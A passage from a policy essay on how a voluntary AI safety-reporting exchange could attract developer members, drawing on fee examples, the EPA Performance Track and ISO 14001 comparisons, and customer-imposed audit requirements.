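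The remaining option is to make membership worth more. If each of the five developers in the fee example got an extra $1.4 million of value from membership, even the safest would pay the flat fee of $3 million. With an extra $1 million, four of them would stay. The added benefit has to be limited to members. Nash points out that companies can enjoy much of what a trade association's lobbying achieves without joining it. Developers can likewise use general safety advice that an exchange publishes for everyone without becoming members.

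Generous rewards don't guarantee a large membership. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Performance Track programme offered facilities with good environmental records benefits such as fewer inspections, and after nearly eight years it had about 500 members. According to Coglianese and Nash's *Government Clubs*, ISO 14001 had about ten times as many in the United States, although its requirements were similar and its rewards smaller. This may be partly because Ford and General Motors had told their suppliers to get the ISO certificate. Coglianese and Nash expect few companies to join any demanding voluntary programme unless the government can offer strong inducements, which politics usually prevents.

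AI developers also have large customers, such as banks and government departments, that could refuse to buy agents from developers outside an exchange. That would bring in careful and careless developers alike, so customers should require more than membership. They could ask for proof that a developer had sent its reports on time and let an auditor search its logs. Qualifying would take much more work for a developer that expected to fail those checks than for a careful one, which would already have done most of it.
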